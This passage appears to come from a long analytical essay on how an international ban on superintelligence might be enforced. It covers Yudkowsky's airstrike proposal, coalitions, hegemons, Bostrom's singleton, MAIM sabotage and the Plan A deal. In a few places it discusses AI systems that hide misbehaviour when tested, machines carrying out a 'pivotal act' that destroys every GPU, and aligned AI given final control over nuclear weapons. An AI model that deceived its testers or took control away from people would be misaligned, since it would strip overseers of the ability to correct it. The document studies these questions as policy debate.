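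The coalition's openness gives an outsider that fears it a safer way to respond. The outsider can join, or stop the prohibited work, and know that this will satisfy the coalition. A laboratory that suspects a rival of preparing a secret weapon has no comparable option.

### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky emphasizes this possibility of avoiding force more than anyone else in the debate, although his best-known statement on the subject reads more like a threat. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he responded in TIME to an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on large AI training runs. He argued that the moratorium had to be indefinite and worldwide, with a ceiling on training that falls as algorithms improve and no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, others should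 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should explicitly rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange.

Vice gave Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* a hostile reading in its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Other critics went further and accused Yudkowsky of wanting to nuke data centers, or of inciting people to attack them. A more careful critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to a reader who had described the piece as a case for "international treaties with teeth". The critic pointed out that such treaties are normally enforced against the states that sign them, whereas Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries that had not signed.

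Yudkowsky soon explained on Twitter that by nuclear risk he meant that a conventional strike might provoke nuclear retaliation from the other country. He accepted that most arms agreements bind only their signatories, and he called it extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike outsiders. In 2026 he said the sentence was about states protecting a ban that was already working, not about somebody attacking one data center in their own country with a truck bomb while the others kept running.

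The text supports him on nuclear first use, since it never proposes any. It also supports him on incitement, since the passage is plainly about what governments should be willing to do. But Vice's title is close to the ranking he asked diplomats to make explicit, and the Forum critic read the sentence correctly. The strike it describes would target a country that made no promise. That is the part that most needs defending, and calling the strike treaty enforcement skips over it.

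### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky defended this view in April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Opponents of AI regulation were claiming that belief in extinction risk leads naturally to such attacks. Yudkowsky grants the libertarian point that law rests on violence. Someone who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses the fine and then tries to escape from jail may end up shot. But in a state that works well, people know this in advance and can simply pay. Only a few bodies, such as the country, the state and the city, use this force, and an ordinary person can learn their rules. People can't predict or avoid a bandit's violence in this way, and most people who aren't political philosophers care about the difference.

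He wants a ban on superintelligence to work this way. It would restrict nearly everyone very little, because few people were planning to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data center. Altman would face only the same law as everyone else, and he could avoid its force by obeying it.

Yudkowsky separately argues that individual violence would fail anyway. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its unneeded chips. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only give everyone slightly more time, rather than save 5 percent of humanity. One reader objected that a few extra months could be valuable if people used them to pass laws or improve safety. That seems right, but Yudkowsky's main conclusion still holds, since only a rule that applies everywhere can remove the danger.

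That argument rules out the Molotov cocktail but not a pivotal act, since machines that destroyed every GPU would also take effect everywhere. On Yudkowsky's account, such machines differ from lawful enforcement because people would get no warning they could heed.

In his hardest example, North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals enough chips to build an unmonitored data center. He would have diplomats sincerely tell Pyongyang that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refused, they would strike. He doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk.

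If the coalition struck the data center, North Korea would probably lose its regime by retaliating. The coalition therefore expects it to hold back, and is prepared to strike. North Korea can foresee this and shuts down the data center before anyone fires. If every step holds, nobody dies, which is the outcome Yudkowsky hopes for.

The coalition's decision to strike is the step most open to doubt. Suppose nuclear retaliation would kill 80 million people and extinction would kill eight billion, a hundred times as many. Let *q* be the chance that North Korea retaliates and *r* the amount by which the strike reduces the chance of extinction. Counting only these deaths, the strike saves lives on average if 100*r* is greater than *q*. If the chance of retaliation is 10 percent, *r* has to be more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would easily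 believe that striking a large enough data center reduces the risk by that much. A government that puts the danger at one in a million would rightly decline to strike.

North Korea therefore has to guess what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about AI. If it thinks that talk of extinction is a pretext for keeping a useful technology from poor countries, it may assume the threat is a bluff. It would also need some assurance that obeying would make it safe, because a regime that expects to be attacked regardless has no reason to give up anything.

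Yudkowsky's remedy is to speak plainly. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic language as conciliatory, and a similar misunderstanding before Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A commenter disputed the first case, saying that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. In the commenter's account, the German embassy in London also supplied translations from pro-appeasement newspapers that supported this belief. If so, blunter wording might not have helped, because a clear threat can still fail if the target's advisers don't believe it.

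### Predictable rules can still be unjust, or one country's

Yudkowsky claims only that people who live under bad laws are better off if they can at least avoid being hurt. He doesn't claim that predictability makes a law just. A law that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest is still bad, even though the peasant can avoid violence by handing it over.

Even that depends on how the laws work. A reader living in Russia replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force had felt strange, and gave Russian fraud law as the reason. By the reader's account, that law is so broad that almost any business breaks it, and the authorities used it against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Such laws exist so that everyone is guilty of something and officials can choose whom to punish. They are public and come from a known source, but nobody can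 stay safe by obeying them.

An AI agreement could be better than this or could drift toward it. The MIRI draft sets a numerical limit on training, so a developer can calculate whether a planned run exceeds it. The ban on research is harder to apply, because a computer scientist with an idea for a faster algorithm might not know whether the ban covers it. According to MIRI, the draft's technical body may also immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the clusters covered and the boundaries of restricted research when waiting would endanger security, with the change lasting 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. There is good reason to allow this, because AI changes quickly, but a legal project could become a target for enforcement within days.

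Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had defended rule-governed force and then assumed that states provide it. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to use force rested on keeping to norms that the king was breaking, not on its official standing. Many states with official standing make exceptions to their own rules whenever it suits them.

A single dominant state could meet Yudkowsky's description, which matters even more for the comparison with a coalition. Suppose the United States announced that it would destroy any unlicensed data center above a certain size, anywhere in the world, and always kept its word. Other countries would have fewer rule-makers to keep track of than under a coalition.

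The American rule might not apply equally to everyone. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "uniform and universal", and in 2023 he insisted that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. A country that destroys its rivals' data centers and keeps its own is using a published rule to win the race. The United States could promise to obey the rule too, but other countries would have little reason to believe it unless their inspectors could look inside American data centers. If it agreed to that and gave the inspectors real powers, it would have done much of what forming a coalition requires.

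The best case for a difference in kind seems to be that shared enforcement can make a rule's author obey it too. Announcing a rule already protects the people who obey it, whoever the author is. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) draws a related contrast with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which mainly aim to keep them from additional states and from terrorists. The MIRI agreement would deny superintelligence to everyone, including the superpowers that enforce it. Equal application still has limits in practice, since it is much easier to imagine the United States and China bombing a data center in North Korea than to imagine anyone bombing one in Nevada.

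### Relying on people instead of an untested AI

A coalition also avoids a purely technical risk, which is that the usual pivotal act gives an AI an enormous task before anyone has seen a system that powerful handle one. Critch lists this among his objections because the AI might be deceptive or have goals its makers don't understand. Yudkowsky has the same worry, because engineers normally make complicated systems safe by watching them fail and trying again, but the first serious failure of a superhuman AI could kill everyone. He adds that current models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may hide misbehavior.

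A laboratory would also have to maintain the effects of its pivotal act. One of Critch's commenters asked what a laboratory is supposed to do the day after it melts the world's GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and chip factories could start replacing the GPUs, so the laboratory would need an AI that could hold off armies and keep watch for years. Building an AI that can do this safely may be nearly as hard as building the fully trustworthy superintelligence that the pivotal act was supposed to provide time to build. A defender replied that the machines that melted the GPUs might be very hard to eradicate and might destroy new GPUs as they appeared. The first commenter expected people to find ways around whatever definition of "GPU" the machines used.

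Inspectors, export licenses and cruise missiles fail too, but people have decades of experience with how they fail, and a single mistake by a customs officer would not destroy the world. If an inspector misses a cluster, someone else may find it later. A coalition might well use AI to sort satellite images or shipping records, but humans can check that work piece by piece.

This reduces one kind of risk for a coalition but exposes it to another. A different commenter on Critch's post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would not need anyone's cooperation, while a ruler with unlimited political power could stop AI without any new technology. Nobody has either ability to that degree, so every realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan that relies less on engineers has to rely more on governments.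 In the North Korean case, the coalition does not depend on AI for anything important, but it does depend on a nuclear-armed dictator staying calm after an airstrike.

The coalition's ordinary tools may also become less effective. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they warn that new AI capabilities or methods could weaken it, and they see no political will to adopt it yet. MIRI thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage. Research outside the coalition would have a head start, though, if a few leading scientists emigrated. A halt also only postpones the need for trust, because someone must still eventually build a superintelligence and rely on it.

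### Wartime coalitions

MIRI explains why rival governments would accept such a demanding agreement by comparing it to past military alliances between rivals and enemies. Athens and Sparta, though rivals, joined forces against Persia in 481 BC. Venice and Spain competed for the Mediterranean but fought the Ottoman fleet together at Lepanto. Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War, nine years after fighting each other. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. Churchill was a lifelong, fierce anti-communist, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union he immediately declared that Russia's danger was Britain's too.

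MIRI draws two lessons from these cases. First, when a threat is grave enough, countries have to set aside old rivalries and ordinary worries about cost. At its peak, the Second World War consumed more than 40 percent of American GDP, and stopping superintelligence should be far cheaper. Second, coalitions form to defeat a threat, whereas an alliance like NATO exists to deter one. MIRI expects some powerful people to be so drawn to the promise of unlimited wealth and power that no threat would deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence, mostly by controlling what they need to build it.

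This fits awkwardly with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Yudkowsky's lawful force works by deterrence, since people see the penalty coming and choose to avoid it. Even a clear warning won't stop someone who would gamble on superintelligence whatever the penalty. The two accounts can be combined if chip controls stop most of these people and threats stop those who can be deterred. But the more people there are who can't be deterred, the more often the coalition would have to use force, and the less its enforcement would resemble a tax law that nearly everyone obeys.

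MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect because the threat from superintelligence is not yet clear to most governments, is not external like an invading army, and may be impossible to defeat. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer with time, and suggests that it is not so hard to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. But the fact that the threat is not external seems to be a more serious problem than this reply allows. An invader's tanks are no use to the country being invaded, whereas each member of an AI coalition could build superintelligence and might hope to profit from it, so the members have to guard against each other as well as against outsiders.

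The wartime examples also provide little evidence about law. The Allies worked with Stalin because they needed him. Their success shows that enemies can cooperate, but it doesn't show that the resulting force is just. The examples are better evidence that a coalition could form than that it would then behave differently from a single power.

Such coalitions also tend not to last. MIRI acknowledges that they hold together only as long as the threat does, and the longest-lived of the seven it lists survived for about ten years. The halt it proposes might have to continue for decades. A retreating army shows that an alliance is working, but a successful ban on superintelligence produces no disaster to point to. After twenty years without one, a new government could reasonably wonder whether the danger had been real.

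## The view that lasting enforcement needs a hegemon or a world authority

A government that comes to doubt the danger can stay in the coalition while others pay for the inspections and take on the risk of strikes. Some people conclude that a ban on superintelligence would last only if one state or institution were strong enough to enforce it alone. If they are right, a coalition is either a temporary measure or an early stage of rule by a single power, and would be closer to a unilateral act than its supporters intend.

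### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argued in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that some dangers may be impossible to remove while many independent powers share the top level of the world order. In an arms race, for example, every country might prefer that all of them stop, but keep building because the others do. A singleton, a single decision-making authority at the top level, could end the race by forbidding it.

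Bostrom uses the term "singleton" broadly. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could count if everyone adopted it and it required them to favor others who followed it. Once enough people followed the code and could detect and punish violations, holdouts would have a selfish reason to join. The MIRI draft works a little like this code, since members sell advanced chips to each other and mostly refuse to sell them to outsiders. But Bostrom also expects a singleton to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory, and the draft's Executive Council would control neither.

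Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands and chiefdoms into nation states and international organizations. This forecast is not a recommendation, and he warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, leaving people no healthier society to flee to or copy.

Bostrom makes a more detailed argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition,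 states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they have no dependable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The protection the world would need depends on the kind of black ball. One kind makes destruction so easy that individuals can cause it, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. With another kind, only a few powerful actors can cause devastation, but they have strong incentives to do so. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear power that strikes first survives almost unharmed. In a note, he suggests that a race to superintelligence could be a real case of this kind, since a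 leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take a bigger risk.

Better policing at home does little when states themselves are the problem. The world would need a way to make them cooperate even when they have strong reasons to cheat or refuse to sign. Bostrom doubts that states would manage this on their own, since they have often failed at easier problems. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also doubts that governments could improvise an agreement once a new danger became obvious. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time the last holdout is ready, a country that had agreed may have changed its mind.

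Effective global governance would offer a simple solution, which is to ban every state from using the technology destructively and inspect them all. For the purposes of the hypothesis, this governance could come from powerful multilateral institutions or from a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom stops short of recommending this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, says little about the reasons against them, and declines to judge which side is stronger. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics often misread Bostrom, and said he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a specific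 case, a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions.

The argument also gives less support for a world authority over AI alone, because Bostrom wants a general ability to survive any black ball, including ones nobody has thought of. Banning one technology that needs rare and conspicuous hardware is a smaller task, and he accepts that it may be prudent to begin with partial measures in particular fields. The Cold War is also mixed evidence for a single authority. The superpowers failed to disarm, but they avoided using their nuclear weapons on each other even though no higher authority restrained them.

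### Hegemonic stability theory

International relations scholars have debated since the 1970s whether states can cooperate for long without a dominant power among them. Hegemonic stability theory is the view that they can't.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic case for this view in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy by keeping its market open to other countries' goods, lending when others stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had once done this but no longer could, and the United States could have done it but would not. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a single stabilizer.

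Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a dominant state makes and enforces the rules because it gains more from the order than it spends maintaining it. But the cost of staying in control rises, rivals acquire the techniques that made the dominant state strong, and eventually a challenger finds it worthwhile to fight to change the rules.

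Neither account suggests that a hegemon would be very dependable. In Kindleberger's history, the United States had the means to stabilize the economy but lacked the will. The country with the most AI chips may likewise have the means to enforce limits on AI but not the will, since it is also leading the race. Gilpin's hegemon enforces the rules only while it benefits from them, and a ban on superintelligence might have to outlast the hegemon's dominance.

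A 2026 LessWrong essay replying to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* raises similar doubts about AI treaties. The writer agrees with Yudkowsky that violence against AI researchers is wrong and useless, but thinks international law can't prevent extinction either, because nobody reliably enforces it against powerful states. In 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain about its sovereignty. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain went to war over it.

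The essay also argues that states would be more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty than to start a nuclear war. Neither superpower expected to come out ahead in a nuclear exchange, but governments may expect whoever builds superintelligence first to win outright. The writer thinks this belief is probably wrong, since a superintelligence that nobody controls would be a catastrophe for its builder too, but governments that hold the belief will still act on it.

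One commenter replied that Ukraine had received a lot of material support, and that outsiders would probably have intervened more if they had seen the war as a threat to humanity's existence. Another compared treaties to ordinary laws, which are real to the extent that someone credibly enforces them. Many countries have laws that the police rarely enforce, but that doesn't make their whole legal system a fiction.

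These replies seem right but limited. The Ukrainian case shows that a promise to another country is weak when keeping it demands sacrifice and the promiser's own survival is not at stake. It is weaker evidence of what states would do if they believed their survival was. It is also poor evidence that a hegemon would do better, because one of the three countries that gave the assurances was the strongest state in the world.

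A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared its call for a treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a war between drug cartels. The critic thought only something like a world government would match the danger. A reader answered that the book asks only that a few large powers agree to bomb any data center they can't monitor. Such an agreement would be far easier to set up than a world government, but each power would still have to help enforce it.

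### Who pays to stop a defector

Suppose that stopping a defector is worth 100 in total to the members of a coalition, and that the losses in money and lives and the risk of retaliation together amount to 30. If one member is a hegemon that receives 50 of the benefit, it gains a net 20 by acting alone. It might want help, but it doesn't need any, and the other members receive the remaining 50 without contributing.

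Now suppose there are ten equal members, who receive 10 each. A member that acted alone would pay 30 to gain 10, so none does. If all ten share the cost, each pays 3 and has a net gain of 7, but each would do better still if only the other nine paid.

Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose new defectors keep appearing, and the members agree that they will all stop cooperating for good if anyone fails to contribute. A member that shirks saves 3 now, assuming the others cover its share, but loses 7 in every later round. If the discount factor *d* is the weight a member gives to a benefit that arrives one round later, the present value of those losses is 7*d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 3 when *d* is at least 0.3, so contributing is then at least as good as shirking.

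That condition is easy to satisfy if defectors appear every year, but harder if they are rare. A government that values each year at 90 percent of the one before gives a benefit ten years away a weight of 0.35, and one twelve years away 0.28. If a defector appeared once every twelve years, the coalition's members would therefore be tempted to shirk. A successful ban could easily have this problem, since few countries would dare to break it. Regular inspections would help, because members would have to pay for them every year and could see who didn't.

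The threat to end cooperation is also hard to believe when survival is at stake. To punish one member for saving 3, the other nine would have to let the next defector build superintelligence, and perhaps die as a result. They would do better to continue without the shirker. If the nine split its share, each would contribute about 3.33 and still come out 6.67 ahead. A member that expects them to continue has little reason to fear the threat.

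But because the others are willing to carry on, enforcement can also survive some shirking. The remaining members keep gaining as long as there are at least four of them. With four members, each pays 7.50 for a benefit of 10 and gains 2.50, whereas with three, each would pay 10 and gain nothing. Once the group has shrunk to four, none wants to leave, because each knows that the other three would then gain nothing by continuing.

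In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states with enough at stake can supply what a hegemon would have supplied. He thought a hegemon's decline might even increase cooperation, because other states could no longer leave the work to it. However, each state would rather benefit from the group's work than contribute to it.

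The same problem can arise with only two powers. Suppose the United States and China each gain 50 if a defector is stopped, and either can stop it alone at a loss of 30. Each would act if it knew the other wouldn't, but would prefer the other to act. If they haven't agreed which of them will act, one possible result is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with the same probability *p*. Acting yields 20 and waiting yields 50*p*. These must be equal in equilibrium, so *p* is 0.4. Both powers then wait 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time, leaving the defector unpunished even though either would have gained by stopping it. With a third power in the same position, the failure rate would rise to 46 percent.

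The two powers can solve this without a higher authority. They could take turns or divide the world into regions, and if they split the burden, each would gain 35 every time. The MIRI draft allows either power to strike, but if that is all it does, each can still wait for the other to act.

Higher stakes also make enforcement more likely. If each power valued stopping the defector at 300 instead of 50, both would wait only 1 percent of the time. So powers that believe their survival is at stake have less need to threaten an end to cooperation, even though that threat is less credible coming from them. A government that no longer believes in the danger is a harder problem, whether it is a coalition member or a hegemon. It may decide that a strike would do it more harm than good, and then it won't act, whatever it has promised.

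Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), explained how institutions can keep cooperation going after a dominant power declines. They give states information about each other's conduct and make bargaining easier. They also link many issues, so a government that cheats on one loses trust on the others. Members of an AI coalition could use such links to punish only the shirker, cutting off its supply of chips or rented computing power while continuing to enforce the ban. That threat is much more believable than a threat to abandon the ban.

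Keohane drew his main cases from trade, money and oil, where states that discover cheating can usually respond in time. If a defector builds superintelligence, however, other states may have no later chance to respond. Keohane also accepted that a hegemon makes institutions easier to create, and that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. His argument therefore gives more reason to think that an AI coalition could survive than that it could form.

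### Rivals that sabotage each other

Rival states might also restrain each other without a coalition if each can destroy what the other values, so that neither gains by cheating. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and then Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang described a version they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly degrade a training run or, in the extreme, bomb the data center. States that expect sabotage have little reason to make such a bid. The three think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

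MAIM avoids much of the dispute over who should bear the burden of enforcement, because the state most threatened by a project has the most to gain from stopping it. It works less well against a small country whose project threatens several powers equally, since each may leave enforcement to the others.

Each act of sabotage is unilateral, because one state carries it out without anyone else's agreement. A single act would rarely be pivotal, since the target could rebuild. But if every state expected sabotage to stop every attempt to build superintelligence, that expectation could have the same effect as a pivotal act, even though nobody had decided on a ban.

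MAIM is therefore quite different from coalition enforcement, which requires agreed rules. The MIRI draft requires a state to explain and defend its strikes, whereas a state that sabotages a rival under MAIM might never admit it. Under MAIM, the target's main protection is its ability to retaliate. If one side became much better at sabotage, or at defending its own data centers, the other would lose that protection, and the arrangement would start to resemble enforcement by a hegemon.

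Another weakness of MAIM is that states have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial training, and the line between them is unclear. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the main danger comes from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI, which makes miscalculation more likely. Under MAIM, governments would have to decide whether to attack during that period.

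In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion and would have less reason to panic. But a hegemon could not safely force a ban on a nuclear-armed rival, which makes hegemony a much less useful solution. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, takes a different view in a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. He thinks an industrial base greatly expanded by AI could build millions of drones and interceptors for every attempted nuclear attack. On his view, the first country to expand this way might no longer have to fear its rivals' weapons, so its rivals would have a strong reason to act before then.

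### Plan A's exposed data centers

Plan A builds mutual vulnerability into a negotiated deal by placing American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival power to keep running. If China discovers that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending messages and destroys the American data centers, and the United States can do the same to China. One government would still decide to strike, but the other would have agreed in advance to be exposed to that strike, unlike a target under MAIM.

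Forethought, a research organization, is broadly sympathetic to the plan but worries that it makes a breakdown more dangerous. The plan holds back software while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's team estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year without the extra chips, it would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040. The side that had complied might have only hours to detect the violation and respond.

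It would also have to be willing to respond. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Forethought points out that the same reasoning would stop China from destroying American data centers, because it would then lose its own. Plan A, however, depends on China destroying them anyway.

China might also weaken itself more than the violator. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each keeps a reserve that the other can't reach, and the American reserve is ten times as large. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each would also need to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. To accept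 these losses, a Chinese leader would have to be very sure that the American project threatened everyone, and not just China's position.

The evidence might not support that much confidence. The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* points out that radar stations can detect a missile launch, and both sides know this, while the sign that an AI project has become dangerous might be a consensus among experts who are known for disagreeing. The critic also warns that a country whose economy relied less on AI could trigger the exchange to gain an advantage. Friedman also sees a danger in placing such valuable property where a rival can destroy it. Nuclear powers protect the forces they would use to retaliate, so neither side has to fire first. If data centers are exposed, a government could be tempted to seize or sabotage its rival's before losing its own.

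A threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, though. If a violator stood to gain 50 by succeeding and lose 100 if its data centers were destroyed, a more than one-in-three chance of destruction would be enough to deter it. But if the gain were 900, because superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, the chance would have to be more than 90 percent. Mutual vulnerability therefore works best when leaders don't think they could control superintelligence, which also gives them less reason to cheat.

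Forethought's possible remedy for hesitation is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but the system would closely resemble the machines that destroy every GPU. An important difference is that the two governments would have consented to it. Everyone would still be relying on an AI to use force correctly the first time, though, which is a risk that coalition enforcement was supposed to avoid.

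Mutual vulnerability is harder to maintain among three powers than between two, and in this respect it is a poor model for a broad coalition. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power after a violation, and China and Europe could cheat together.

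Forethought leans toward a different starting point, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software advance slowly. A breakdown of the limits would then be less explosive, but software is easier to steal than a data center, so secret projects would benefit more from any progress.

### How long enforcement has to last

Even a well-designed arrangement is less likely to survive the longer it must last. The Plan A team estimates, in a figure Friedman cites, that the deal has roughly a 48 percent chance of breaking down or being badly weakened in its first decade. If that risk stayed the same each decade, the deal would have about a 27 percent chance of lasting twenty years intact and a 14 percent chance of lasting thirty. The constant rate is a simplification, since trust might grow with practice or new technology might undermine the controls.

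Plan A addresses this with a deadline. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Agreements fall apart, and the 1.5 percent of chips each side might hide could give that side a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. He also thinks that delaying AI for too long would leave people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that AI could help prevent.

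A member of the Plan A team says the estimate for hidden projects assumes that one would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, the team describes "substantial uncertainty" about its modeling and says its members had different intuitions. The margin is small in any case, because the plan holds off superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040, and a hidden project that needed only seven years would finish before the plan ends.

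Plan A can do without a world authority for a decade partly because it is meant to create something like one at the end. Once people are confident that their AI systems are fully aligned, meaning that the systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, Plan A would give those systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders would continue to make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch. The deal between the two governments would no longer have to hold by itself, because the AI systems would prevent either government from using force to overturn it. This would be close to Bostrom's singleton, although it is debatable whether several countries' AI systems bargaining with each other count as one agency.

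*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* concludes that governments will have to limit access to advanced AI everywhere for as long as the danger lasts, unless someone carries out a pivotal act or safe AI systems prove able to defend against unsafe ones. A commenter doubted that any society had ever been stable enough to maintain such limits permanently, and feared what a society that managed it would be like.

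Shulman thinks enforcement can end, or at least become easy, much sooner. If an AI is aligned well enough to do research and run industry and security forces, it can expand to the limits of available technology and use unclaimed resources in space. A dangerous AI built later would then have an overwhelming disadvantage in resources, even if it caught up technologically. If a technology let a small actor destroy everyone, the larger civilization would discover it first and could safely enforce a ban if it couldn't negotiate a treaty. So Shulman thinks the need for a ban after AGI comes almost entirely from failures to align it.

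The post's author replied that most people would find such an expansion terrifying and want to restrain it, and that an AI that really served them would have to listen. The author also doubted that an AI capable of taking over the world could necessarily build industry in space. Shulman's argument shortens the time a human coalition has to hold, but it assumes that aligned AI and its owners would become too strong for anyone to challenge. He points out that this need not violate any state's sovereignty. It would still give someone the kind of advantage that hegemonic stability theory relies on, unless many countries shared control of the AI.

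The MIRI draft has no such deadline. Its two-member council could probably enforce the limits while training a dangerous system takes a large data center, provided both governments still believe in the danger. But if the computation required fell threefold every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about ten in a little over eight years. Building superintelligence would then be more like building Bostrom's bomb made of glass and a battery, and there would be far too many potential builders for two governments to watch from outside.

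If superintelligence became cheap to build, every state would have to police its own population, and a single state that refused, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, could endanger the rest. Bostrom imagines everyone in such a world having to wear a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. If the collars cost $140 per person a year, they would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. His argument for a world authority is much stronger in that situation than it is today. Whether a coalition could avoid that situation depends largely on whether a ban on research can keep superintelligence expensive to build.

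## Consent and the states that never agreed

A state that refuses to police its own laboratories may not have broken any promise, though people often speak of "enforcing" an AI agreement as if every target had cheated. A coalition might use force against three kinds of state: a party that breaks the agreement, a former party that has withdrawn, and a state that never joined.

### Parties, former parties and outsiders

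Consent justifies force most easily against a party that cheats. If a member of the MIRI agreement secretly trains a system above the limit, it has already accepted both the limit and the article that lets other members destroy illegal hardware. It has also benefited from the other members' restraint while cheating. It can still object that a strike was excessive or relied on bad evidence, but not that it never consented.

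Even a party's consent has limits. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets the other parties respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending the treaty, but that would be useless here because ending the ban would free the violator to continue. The Convention also allows a treaty to include its own remedies, as the MIRI draft does. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly agree, years in advance, to an attack that it opposes when it happens. There is some precedent in the African Union, whose members gave it a right to intervene on their territory in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

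A party to the MIRI agreement also consents to rules it has not seen. The Executive Council can amend any article by consensus among its members, and other parties can only make suggestions. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally doesn't bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty may say otherwise. A country that joined to stop superintelligence could therefore find that the United States and China had added a ban on something else, and its main remedy would be to leave.

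An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave ordinary members much more control. Each had one vote in a conference that set policy and elected ten of the council's fifteen members, and any single member could block an amendment. The later draft is easier to adjust, but joining it is closer to agreeing in advance to whatever terms are set later.

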